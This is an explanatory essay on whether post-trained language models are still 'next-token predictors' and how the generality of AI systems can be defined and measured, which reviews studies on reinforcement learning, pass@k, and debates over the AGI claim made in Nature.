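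We also can't tell how many tasks a model can do from whether it uses heuristics or a world model. Othello-GPT has a world model but plays only one game. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using heuristics, and it can use those heuristics to work out when a journal article was published.

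## Are today's systems still next-token predictors?

Post-trained models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku still give a probability to every possible next token. But in much of post-training, developers no longer reward a model for matching text that somebody wrote.

### Imitating example answers

Post-training often begins with a collection of prompts and good answers to them. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the loss for this stage as

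loss = −average of log p(answer | prompt)

where the average covers the collected examples. By the chain rule, this is the sum of the losses on each answer's tokens. Supervised fine-tuning, as researchers call this stage, is therefore still next-token prediction, but on text that developers have chosen. In the collection, unlike on the web, an answer always follows the question.

Kelsey Piper's article *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026) illustrates the difference post-training makes. Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, which continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire" and an invented career. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", GPT-2 continued with a story about a Mrs. Taylor who no longer answered the question. Claude named the right president in a poem that began "In eighteen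 eighty, Rutherford B. Hayes".

The comparison exaggerates the effect of post-training, because GPT-2 is also much smaller and older than Claude. Piper acknowledges that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor. A better base model could often answer correctly through in-context learning.

### Rewards from human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer. This network then gives each new answer a score, R. Li and Liu describe the usual objective, which is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

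average of R(prompt, answer) − β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

The average covers answers the model itself writes. p₀ stands for the model's probabilities before this stage and q for its probabilities now. KL measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. The formula doesn't compare the answer with any existing text.

The best possible q under this objective is

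q(answer | prompt) = p₀(answer | prompt) × exp(R / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model responds to a question with more questions 90% of the time and with an answer 10% of the time. If the answer scores one point higher and β is 0.25, the formula multiplies the odds of an answer by about 55, which raises its probability from 10% to 86%. An answer that started at one in a billion would only rise to about one in 18 million. With these settings, training can turn an occasional behaviour into the normal one, but a behaviour that almost never occurred remains very rare.

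### Rewards for checked results

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the training objective as the average reward over the model's own answers. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Some developers also add a penalty for moving away from the original model.

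In a common version of this training, the model writes several answers to each problem, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The program then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

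*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this post-training in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The text so far is the state, and each possible next token is an action. Unlike pretraining, which counts only one token as correct at each position, post-training gives two solutions the same reward if both reach the right result, even if they share almost no words.

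### From predictions to decisions

An experiment with small models shows how this changes what a model's probabilities mean. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained GPT-style models on nine million text puzzles. In one kind of puzzle, a player wants to open a chest and has a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does.

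After k failures of the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The players in the training games switched to the hammer with exactly these probabilities. The base models learned to predict them well, giving the hammer 22% after one failure and 56% after two.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then rewarded the models for escaping the room. The probability of the hammer fell to 10% after one failure, when trying the key again is the better choice, and rose to 77% after two, when switching is better. The models now made better decisions but predicted less accurately what the players in the training games did. If the hammer comes next 57% of the time, a model that gives it 77% has an average loss of 1.13 bits on that choice, compared with 0.99 for a model that gives it 56%.

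After the second stage, the models in this experiment still gave every token a probability, but these probabilities no longer estimated how the training text would continue. Calling such a model a next-token predictor correctly describes the format of its output, but no longer describes everything it learned to do.

### Piper's argument and a reply

Piper argues that calling today's chatbots next-token predictors is misleading. She uses Joseph Heath's term "highbrow misinformation" for claims that are seldom technically false but leave educated readers with the wrong idea. She was responding to a June 2025 article in *The Atlantic* by Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote that language models produce text by statistically guessing which word is likely to follow another. Piper objects that building a predictor is only the first step in making a chatbot, and that chatbots now carry out long tasks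 on their own.

She also points out that a chatbot can write a deliberately surprising sentence on request. She concludes that prediction is something a model can do, and even use in reverse, rather than what the model is. Her example shows that models can write more than commonplace sentences. But a pure predictor could do the same, because a surprising sentence is the likely continuation of a request for one.

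A reader of The Argument replied that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production. On this view, fine-tuning and hidden instructions shift the predictions, but almost all of the information is already in the base model. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) summarises the same objection as the claim that post-training only adds layers to a machine that runs on next-token prediction. Alexander answers that the objection confuses the process that shaped a system with the way the system works.

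The reader is right about the output, and Shanahan makes the same point with the function claim. Li and Liu's formula gives the reader very little further support by itself, even though it describes the improved model as a reweighted version of the earlier one. A language model gives every string some probability, however tiny, so we can describe any language model as a reweighting of any other, including one with random weights.

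For this reason, Li and Liu ask which answers a model can produce within a limited number of attempts. They call training capability elicitation if it makes those answers more reliable, and capability creation if it brings new answers within reach. Piper makes the strong claim that almost all the intelligent behaviour we see comes from work done after pretraining. A reader can reject that claim and still agree with her that the label misleads people.

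### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski and colleagues also think post-training makes the label "just a next-token predictor" wrong, because it changes what the model is for. They compare post-training with the histories of two household products. In their account, Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and adapted it by adding colours and moulds. WD-40 was made to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the manufacturer doesn't seem to have changed the basic formula for that purpose.

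Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a new use gives a product a new function only if someone also develops the product for that use. They conclude that Play-Doh became a toy, while WD-40 is still just a water displacer. They liken language models to Play-Doh because developers train the models further to answer questions and give advice.

This argument works best for reinforcement learning. Rewards, like the changes to Play-Doh, can make a product better for its new purpose even if they make it worse for the old one, as happened in the puzzle experiment. The case is less clear for supervised fine-tuning, which still uses the next-token loss, so the change of function depends on why the developers chose the training examples.

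But we can't learn much from this argument about how many tasks a system can do. GPT-3 had no post-training, so by this standard it was just a next-token predictor, yet it could translate and answer questions. Training it further to write only medical reports would give it a new function but might make it narrower. Grzankowski and colleagues are right that a post-trained model isn't *just* a next-token predictor, but we have to test its breadth separately.

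### Can the base model already do it?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, made Li and Liu's question about elicitation and creation more pressing. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning on checkable results directly to a base model, without first training it on example answers, and the model's performance in mathematics improved greatly. Yue and colleagues report that many people came to believe this kind of training lets models discover new ways of reasoning, such as checking and revising their own work.

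Yue and colleagues tested this belief by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any one attempt. Its average chance of solving a problem is 2% with one attempt and 99% with 256. Reinforcement learning might raise the chance per attempt to 80% on one problem and reduce it to zero on the other. The average would then rise to 40% with one attempt, which looks like a large improvement, but fall to 50% with 256.

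Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem.

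Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes, since a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) gives this as a reason not to treat pass@k as a perfect measure of reasoning. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems on one benchmark, and for five of six on a harder one. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain success in programming, where an answer has to pass every test.

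These results are strong evidence that the trained models' skills were largely present in the base models, and they count against Piper's view that almost all intelligent behaviour comes from later training. But a correct answer that appears once in 200 attempts doesn't help much if the user can't tell which attempt is right. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model much more useful without increasing the range of problems it could in principle solve.

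### Longer training and harder problems

ProRL, a 2025 project, challenged this conclusion by running reinforcement learning for longer than usual. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports that such prolonged training expanded the range of problems the model could solve most where the starting model was weak.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested a later version, ProRL v2, and 19 other models, all trained from models that had already learned to reason at length rather than from base models. Yang gave each model eight attempts per problem and divided its improvement into three parts: finishing within the token limit more often, answering correctly more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model always got wrong. At the token limit used in its training, ProRL v2's entire gain on physics problems came from finishing more often.

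Across all 20 models, solving new problems contributed at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of these successes held up. Giving the starting model only eight attempts makes the result more convincing, because a trained model should easily have solved something that its starting model had missed eight times.

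Other studies have found larger effects. *AuXSpec* trained a model with 27 billion weights to turn descriptions of programs into precise conditions that a computer can check. With 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved 85.7% of problems after supervised fine-tuning and 96.3% after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning version solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned version didn't, and missed only one that the fine-tuned version solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so we can't rule out that the fine-tuned version would catch up with more attempts.

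Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied a model that could search a small collection of documents. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each question, the model solved 77 of 100 such questions before reinforcement learning and 81 after it. It solved five questions it had previously missed and missed one it had previously solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a new ability.

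Zhai and colleagues' comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more persuasive. They trained one version to imitate expert searches on the same 200 practice problems, and it solved only 73 of the 100 questions. The version trained with reinforcement learning could solve nine questions that the imitator couldn't, and failed on one that the imitator could solve.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for these conflicting results. They pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with two to ten steps, then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. Reinforcement learning didn't increase the number of two- to ten-step problems that the models could solve within 128 attempts. But training on problems of 11 to 14 steps improved performance on longer problems by up to 42%.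 Training on much longer problems didn't have this benefit.

On this account, reinforcement learning adds ability when problems are slightly too hard for the base model. Many problems in ordinary mathematics tests are of kinds that web text already covers, so reinforcement learning has less to add. The models tested had only 100 million weights and the problems were artificial, but the explanation fits the larger studies reasonably well.

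### How rare is too rare?

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' puzzles help explain why difficulty matters so much. The researchers changed the training games so that players rarely switched from the key to the hammer in time. When players switched in at most one in 232 decisions made after two failures, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs taught the model to switch. The training even made switching rarer, because it kept rewarding use of the key, which usually works.

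They could predict whether a run would succeed by estimating how many groups of attempts would include at least one in which the model switched and won. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of success. When they allowed four or eight times as much training at the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs succeeded. An ability that seems out of reach may therefore only need more attempts, although a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original amount of training.

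A successful run usually taught the model to switch to another tool after a failure in all nine kinds of puzzle tested. In one case, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points on a rule for which the model had never tried the alternative during reinforcement learning. Training had reinforced a general habit of switching, which the model applied to a new case. This is not clearly an example of either adding an ability or bringing out an existing one.

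The limit also depends on the reward. When Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for writing an exact film quotation, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to produce it reliably, but one that started at 0.5% did not. They found that rewards for partial success can teach a model behaviour it almost never produces at first, because each small improvement makes the next easier to find.

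Developers can also show a model some solutions before reinforcement learning. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this with a few solutions by a teacher to problems at the edge of what each model could solve. On average, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the base model, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. We can't credit the 9.8-point gain to the reward alone, because the teacher's solutions supply information from outside the model.

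### What systems can do in 2026

While writing her article in 2026, Piper asked Claude to find a base model that would run on her laptop, and it installed GPT-2 within five minutes. In another window, Claude was changing the code of a video game for her. It had added about three dozen minor characters, and when the game crashed, it found her screenshot of the error message, worked out the cause and fixed it.

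These are one user's experiences with tasks she chose herself. The reader who criticised her article had asked a Claude model to add a major feature to a program, and spent about as much time finding the bugs as the model had saved. But Piper's examples show one system using written instructions, an image, a command line and a large body of unfamiliar code. *AuXSpec*'s 96.3% on program specifications, from the same year, is a more careful measurement, but it covers a single skill and allowed up to 256 attempts.

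We can't credit these results to next-token prediction alone, because the systems had all gone through post-training. For *AuXSpec*, one stage of that training, reinforcement learning, raised the score by 10.6 points. Piper's examples also depended on software that let Claude run commands and see the results. Without such software, a base model might write a plausible installation command, but it couldn't see the resulting error message and respond to it. Similarly, the model in Zhai and colleagues' experiment couldn't search for a director's nationality until its first search had returned the director's name.

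Much of these systems' ability still comes from pretraining. *AuXSpec*'s model solved most of the problems before reinforcement learning began, and Claude's knowledge of file formats and programming languages probably came largely from text. To measure each contribution properly, someone would have to compare Claude with its own base model, given the same tools and tasks, rather than with GPT-2.

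### Sutskever on choosing what to train

In November 2025, Sutskever discussed the effects of this newer training with Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was puzzled that models do well on difficult tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary use. For example, someone asks a model to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When the person points this out, the model brings back the first.

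Sutskever suggested two explanations. The one he called "more whimsical" was that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded and narrowly focused. The other was that developers have to decide which tasks to build and reward in reinforcement learning, whereas in pretraining, he said, they didn't have to choose the data because the answer was "everything". He thinks they often take inspiration for those tasks from the tests they want a new model to do well on.

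Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, but with even more practice. In his view, the basic problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Patel wondered whether pretraining is so different, since it might amount to 10,000 hours of practice in every subject at once. If so, a base model's breadth comes more from the range of its data than from an ability to generalise. This fits the earlier comparison of chess games with web pages.

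The evidence that reinforcement learning narrows models is mixed. Yue and colleagues' trained models solved fewer problems than their base models when both had many attempts. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) adds that a model may lose some earlier abilities even if its score on this measure, pass@k, rises. But training on one subject can help with another. In Yang's study, 16 of the 20 models started from models that already finished nearly all their answers within the token limit. All 16 became more reliable at physics, although physics made up at most about 1% of the reinforcement learning data in the mixes that developers published.

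Physics problems involve a lot of mathematics, so this is a modest kind of generalisation. Zhai and colleagues found no such benefit when they trained a model to search for information. After the training, the model solved three mathematics problems it had previously failed and failed three it had previously solved, so its score stayed at 84 out of 100. The training didn't make the model noticeably narrower either.

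## Is generality a property of the objective, the behaviour or the mechanisms?

People who call a language model general may be describing its training objective, the tasks it performs or the computations it uses to perform them. A model can be general in one of these senses but not in another. Othello-GPT has a well-organised world model but can only list Othello moves. GPT-2 attempted many tasks, although its objective had the same form as that of a model trained only on chess notation.

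### The objective

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that next-token prediction is itself general. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), he accepts that developers train language models on one specific task, just as they train chess engines, but thinks this task is special because it requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He calls language "AGI-complete" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig made a similar case in 2023 in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, which compared the models of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow by later standards but already general-purpose.

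To assess this view, we need a way to compare the generality of objectives. Suppose we fix the training text and a maximum excess loss, then list every task a system must be able to do to stay within that maximum. We could call one objective more general than another, on that text, if its list contains everything on the other's list and more. If the objective is to name the language of each web page, the list contains little besides recognising languages. For next-token prediction on the same pages, the list grows very long as the permitted excess loss approaches zero.

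At zero excess loss, LLaDA's objective of filling in hidden tokens would have the same list as next-token prediction, because either objective then determines the probability of every text. So next-token prediction is exactly as general as any other way of learning the full distribution of text.

The list also depends on the training text. For Karvonen's chess model, it contains little besides following a game of chess. The loss is an average over a particular text, so the chess model and GPT-2 strictly had different objectives. "Next-token prediction" therefore names a general objective only when we specify that the text is broad, such as text from the web.

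The hardest case for this answer is the regression experiment by Raventós and colleagues, in which the objective and the data together favoured a narrow predictor. The transformer learned to solve new tasks only because it did not reach the lowest possible training loss. The star-graph models, by contrast, failed to learn a skill that their objective rewarded. The objective and the training text determine what training rewards, but the trained model may be broader or narrower than that.

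Musser also raises the difficulty that language is separate from reasoning in people. Someone with brain damage may lose the ability to speak or understand words but still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. If he is right, that is a fact about how trained models work, and we can't learn it from the objective.

### Behaviour

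Most definitions of generality in AI research measure it by the number of tasks a system can do. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems separately on how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them. The performance scale runs from "emerging", which is about as good as an unskilled person, through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". It rates AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow, and the first version of ChatGPT as general but only emerging. The paper deliberately leaves out how a system gets its results.

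The EU's AI Act similarly defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Since regulators can't test every task, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They make an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech.

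GPT-2 would fall well below this threshold. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so one pass through roughly 10 billion tokens with its 1.5 billion weights took about 10²⁰ operations. GPT-2 would have needed about 1,000 such passes to reach the threshold. The rule therefore tests for breadth combined with a certain level of skill, not breadth alone.

### Measuring breadth

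Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose replacing the question of whether a model is intelligent with a measurement of how generally it performs. They define a model's generality as

average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

where f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q specifies how often each task comes up.

They argue that this definition needs neither a fixed list of important tasks nor a hidden property called intelligence. In their thought experiment, three engineers each design a robot for handball, badminton and polo. One optimises average performance across all three sports and succeeds. Another prepares only for handball and badminton, so the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and finds none. The story illustrates that we can measure breadth without assuming a common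 cause. It isn't evidence that there is no common cause, because it stipulates the third engineer's result.

The average also doesn't measure what people usually mean by breadth. A model that is perfect at five out of ten equally common tasks and useless at the rest scores 0.5, and so does a model that gets half marks on all ten. And if 60% of the tasks in Q are chess problems, a perfect chess program scores at least 0.6. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that, for this reason, a claim of general intelligence is undefined until someone specifies how to weight the tasks.

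Dhar and colleagues recognise that an average is not enough. Following earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and others, they also plot a model's success rate ψ against the difficulty h of the tasks and measure how spread out its successes are:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks a model solves, and 1/S is the second measure of generality. A model scores well if it solves nearly all tasks up to some difficulty and fails on harder ones, and badly if its successes are scattered across difficulties.

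But if a model solves every task up to difficulty H and none beyond it, S² is H³/12. 1/S is then about 3.5 for a model that stops at difficulty 1 and about 0.11 for one that stops at difficulty 10, so the weaker model counts as 32 times more general. The formula therefore makes sense only for comparing models with the same total success. It also measures consistency across levels of difficulty, not variety of tasks, so a chess program tested only on chess problems could score very well.

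### The *Nature* comment

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego answered yes. They count a system as generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. This requires breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.

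Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from behaviour because we don't look inside other people's heads to verify that they understand, as they are quoted saying in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Erika Johnson, in the university's account of their article, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think leading models reach the first two levels, and that we can't fairly demand the third because few people reach it.

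On one reading, the "stochastic parrot" objection is that models only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Olympiad organisers write new problems each year, so strong results on them count against this claim. A critic can still say that the new problems resemble old ones.

Critics often express this by saying that models only interpolate between training examples and can't extrapolate beyond them. A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* replies that this distinction is hard to apply when each example has many dimensions. Suppose we describe each example by d independent numbers and have 1,000 training examples. The chance that a new example falls between the smallest and largest training values on every number is

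(1 − 2/1001)ᵈ

which is 98% for ten numbers, 14% for 1,000 and about two in a billion for 10,000. Almost every new example then counts as extrapolation, in the sense that at least one of its numbers is outside the training range. So "it only interpolates" is either false or needs a better definition of what counts as new.

Chen and colleagues also define a world model by behaviour, as the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. This can be quite demanding. A detour is a change of circumstances, and the network trained on the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan nearly always failed once a tenth of its moves were detours, although it succeeded on ordinary routes.

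However, a reader of Daily Nous points out that they define general intelligence by what people can do but then dismiss requiring physical tasks as bias toward humans. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that "cognitive tasks" usually means tasks that require intelligence, which makes their definition circular. They could avoid both problems by listing the tasks, but the result would then depend on the list, as *The Relativity of AGI* points out.

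People are also an awkward standard for generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, ask whether humans are truly general. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply to the comment, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so a model might match some of them and not others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. If they are right, there may be no useful single answer to whether a system is at human level, even when we know how well it does on every task.

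### Is success on tests enough?

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues have weakened the original meaning of AGI. They trace that meaning to Legg and Hutter (2007), who defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They think this ability requires coping with unfamiliar conditions, which benchmarks don't measure well. Developers can also train models on the benchmarks or on very similar material.

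Some of their evidence is dated, such as estimates from 2023 of how many workplace tasks AI could do reliably. A more interesting study found that language models and people often gave a news source the same final rating, but when the evidence was mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a reason to look beyond behaviour to the underlying process. But withholding judgement is also behaviour, so someone who defines generality by behaviour can accept the study as a good reason to test more than final answers.

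Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that engineers build language models to produce text that looks intelligent, so judging them by whether their text looks intelligent is circular. This is a good objection to using conversation as a test, but a much weaker one to using tasks whose results we can check independently. Salvaggio himself says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

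Feser goes further and says that computers can only simulate intelligence, however well they perform, just as a stage magician's methods can only simulate magic. Whether or not he is right about intelligence, this doesn't affect how many tasks a system can do. A program that produces a correct French translation has actually produced one, unlike a magician who only appears to saw someone in half.

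### The look-up table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a message, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass any typed test, but Block thought it obvious that it has no intelligence of its own. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, used the same example in a comment on Daily Nous to argue that Chen and colleagues' definition fails immediately.

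Nobody could build the full table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰ strings of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. We could save space by storing only sensible text. If text carries about 3 bits of information per token, there are about 2³ⁿ typical texts of n tokens. That is about 10¹⁸ texts of 20 tokens, which we could conceivably store, but about 10⁹⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

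Maudlin says that size is irrelevant, because the example shows that the right output doesn't logically require intelligence. He is right about that. But he also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, which assumes that language models are unintelligent.

The size of an actual machine affects what we can infer from its behaviour. GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights take up about 48 billion bits at 32 bits each, far too few to store a reply to every 100-token message. If a machine of that size answers a wide range of new messages well, it must be using some of its parts for many different messages. Good behaviour doesn't guarantee this in principle, but it is strong evidence of it in a small enough machine.

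The example is also a weaker objection to a definition of generality than to one of intelligence. The table can translate, add and give advice about bears, so someone who counts tasks should call it general up to its length limit. That sounds odd mainly because we expect a general system to cope with things its builder didn't prepare it for, and the table's builder prepared it for every input within that limit.

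### Are people and models comparable?

Chen and colleagues want to judge models by the same evidence we use for people. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) replies that the two cases aren't symmetrical. We don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, so we can only explain that behaviour by intelligence. Vannacci says we have another explanation for language models, because we know they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction". He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour.

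This reply conflates the objective with the algorithm in the weights. We know how developers trained the model, but we mostly don't know what steps it learned. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that researchers don't understand why they were successful. Vannacci's standard would also be impossible to meet, since some physical mechanism accounts for everything a computer does. If we applied it to people, we would have to stop calling them intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain.

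Maudlin gives a better version of the argument. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If they learned that factories were making convincing fake apples, a glance would no longer be enough. In the same way, he argues, we should use what we know about where a system came from when we interpret its behaviour.

This is a good reason not to interpret a model's score on a human exam the way we would interpret a person's. When a law graduate passes the bar exam, we can assume that they can also read a clock and remember a client's name, because almost everyone who can pass the exam can do those things. We can't make the same assumption about a model. Behaviour may still be the right thing to measure, but we have to test a model on many more tasks before we conclude that it is broad.

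### Learning new skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns new skills. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his view, benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. Chollet's definition of intelligence therefore accounts for what was built into the system, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If one system masters a new kind of puzzle after ten examples and another needs ten million, they end up equally skilled, but Chollet considers the first much more intelligent.

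This rules out the look-up table. The table might appear to learn a new game during a conversation, but it acquires no skill, because its builder had already stored every reply.

Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but if both players take up an unfamiliar game, we should expect the faster learner to do better, as with Sutskever's two students of competitive programming. The reply works if generality means the range of tasks a system can already do, but not if it means the range it could learn.

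It is hard to decide what counts as experience in Chollet's approach. A base model that picks up a new task from three examples in its prompt looks very efficient if we ignore pretraining, but LLaMA3 had first learned from 15 trillion tokens. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day for 20 years would hear about 220 million, so LLaMA3 read roughly 70,000 times as much. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have. But hundreds of millions of years of evolution have already shaped a baby's brain, and we could regard pretraining as partly a replacement for that.

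Chollet also created ARC, a series of benchmarks of unfamiliar puzzles, to measure this kind of learning. Dhar and colleagues found that models with higher scores on two versions of ARC did not reliably do better on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, or on tests of practical tasks. They see this as a weakness of ARC, but it could also mean that learning new skills is different from having many useful ones, as Chollet claims.

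### Mechanisms

Suppose a system translates between 100 languages. It could contain 9,900 separate translators, one for each ordered pair of languages. Or it could contain 100 parts that each turn one language into a shared representation of meaning, and 100 that each turn this representation back into one language. Both designs might get the same score on every pair we test. But if the training data contains no translations from Basque into Welsh, only the design with the shared representation is likely to be able to translate that pair.

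The best argument for locating generality in the mechanisms is that shared computation gives us a reason to expect success on new combinations of tasks, while a record of success covers only the tasks someone has tested. *Against LLM Reductionism* observes that larger language models can do tasks their predecessors couldn't, even though their design and training process are essentially the same. To explain the difference, we have to say what the larger models learned.

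Causal abstraction is one method of looking for shared computation, and the same reader of Leiter Reports recommends it over asking whether models interpolate. The researcher starts with a simple algorithm that the model might be using, such as adding a, b and c by first computing s = a + b and then s + c. The researcher runs the model on 2 + 3 + 4 and again on 5 + 1 + 7, then copies the activations that seem to represent s from the second run into the first. If the model uses s as the algorithm does, it should now answer 6 + 4 = 10 instead of 9. The researcher repeats this with many pairs of sums and counts how often the prediction is right.

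To measure reuse, we could take a component that passes this test on one task and make similar swaps in others:

reuse = swaps in other tasks with the predicted effect / swaps tried in other tasks

A separate translator for each language pair would score close to 0, and a shared representation close to 1. In the Anthropic experiment that exchanged concepts such as France and China, about 40% of the swaps worked, which gives a rough idea of what to expect from a commercial model. A low score could mean that the model doesn't reuse the component or that the researchers identified it imperfectly.

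Shared computation is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for breadth. Othello-GPT has shared computation but is narrow. A phone with 1,000 unrelated apps can do many things without sharing computation between them, although it won't learn to do anything that isn't in one of the apps.

If generality required a single mechanism behind every ability, people might not count as general either. Some patients who lose language can still play chess, which suggests that the human mind relies partly on separate faculties. A more reasonable requirement is that a system can combine its abilities in ways nobody prepared it for, and we can test this by observing its behaviour as well as by examining its mechanisms.

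### Confusing levels of optimisation

In a February 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that critics confuse the process that shaped a model with the way the model works. He relies mainly on a comparison with evolution. Evolution shaped people by favouring whatever helped them survive and reproduce, he writes, but someone doing a mathematics problem is thinking about mathematics, not reproduction. Similarly, a monk who takes a vow of celibacy makes that decision with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction.

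Alexander then makes a closer comparison, between next-token prediction and the way brains learn. Evolution couldn't store everything a person needs to know in the genome, so it produced brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, a brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. A child learns addition partly because it helps the child predict what a teacher will say after "three plus three is". AI companies likewise produce a model's knowledge through next-token prediction instead of writing it by hand. Alexander concludes that if this makes a model a mere predictor, people are mere predictors too.

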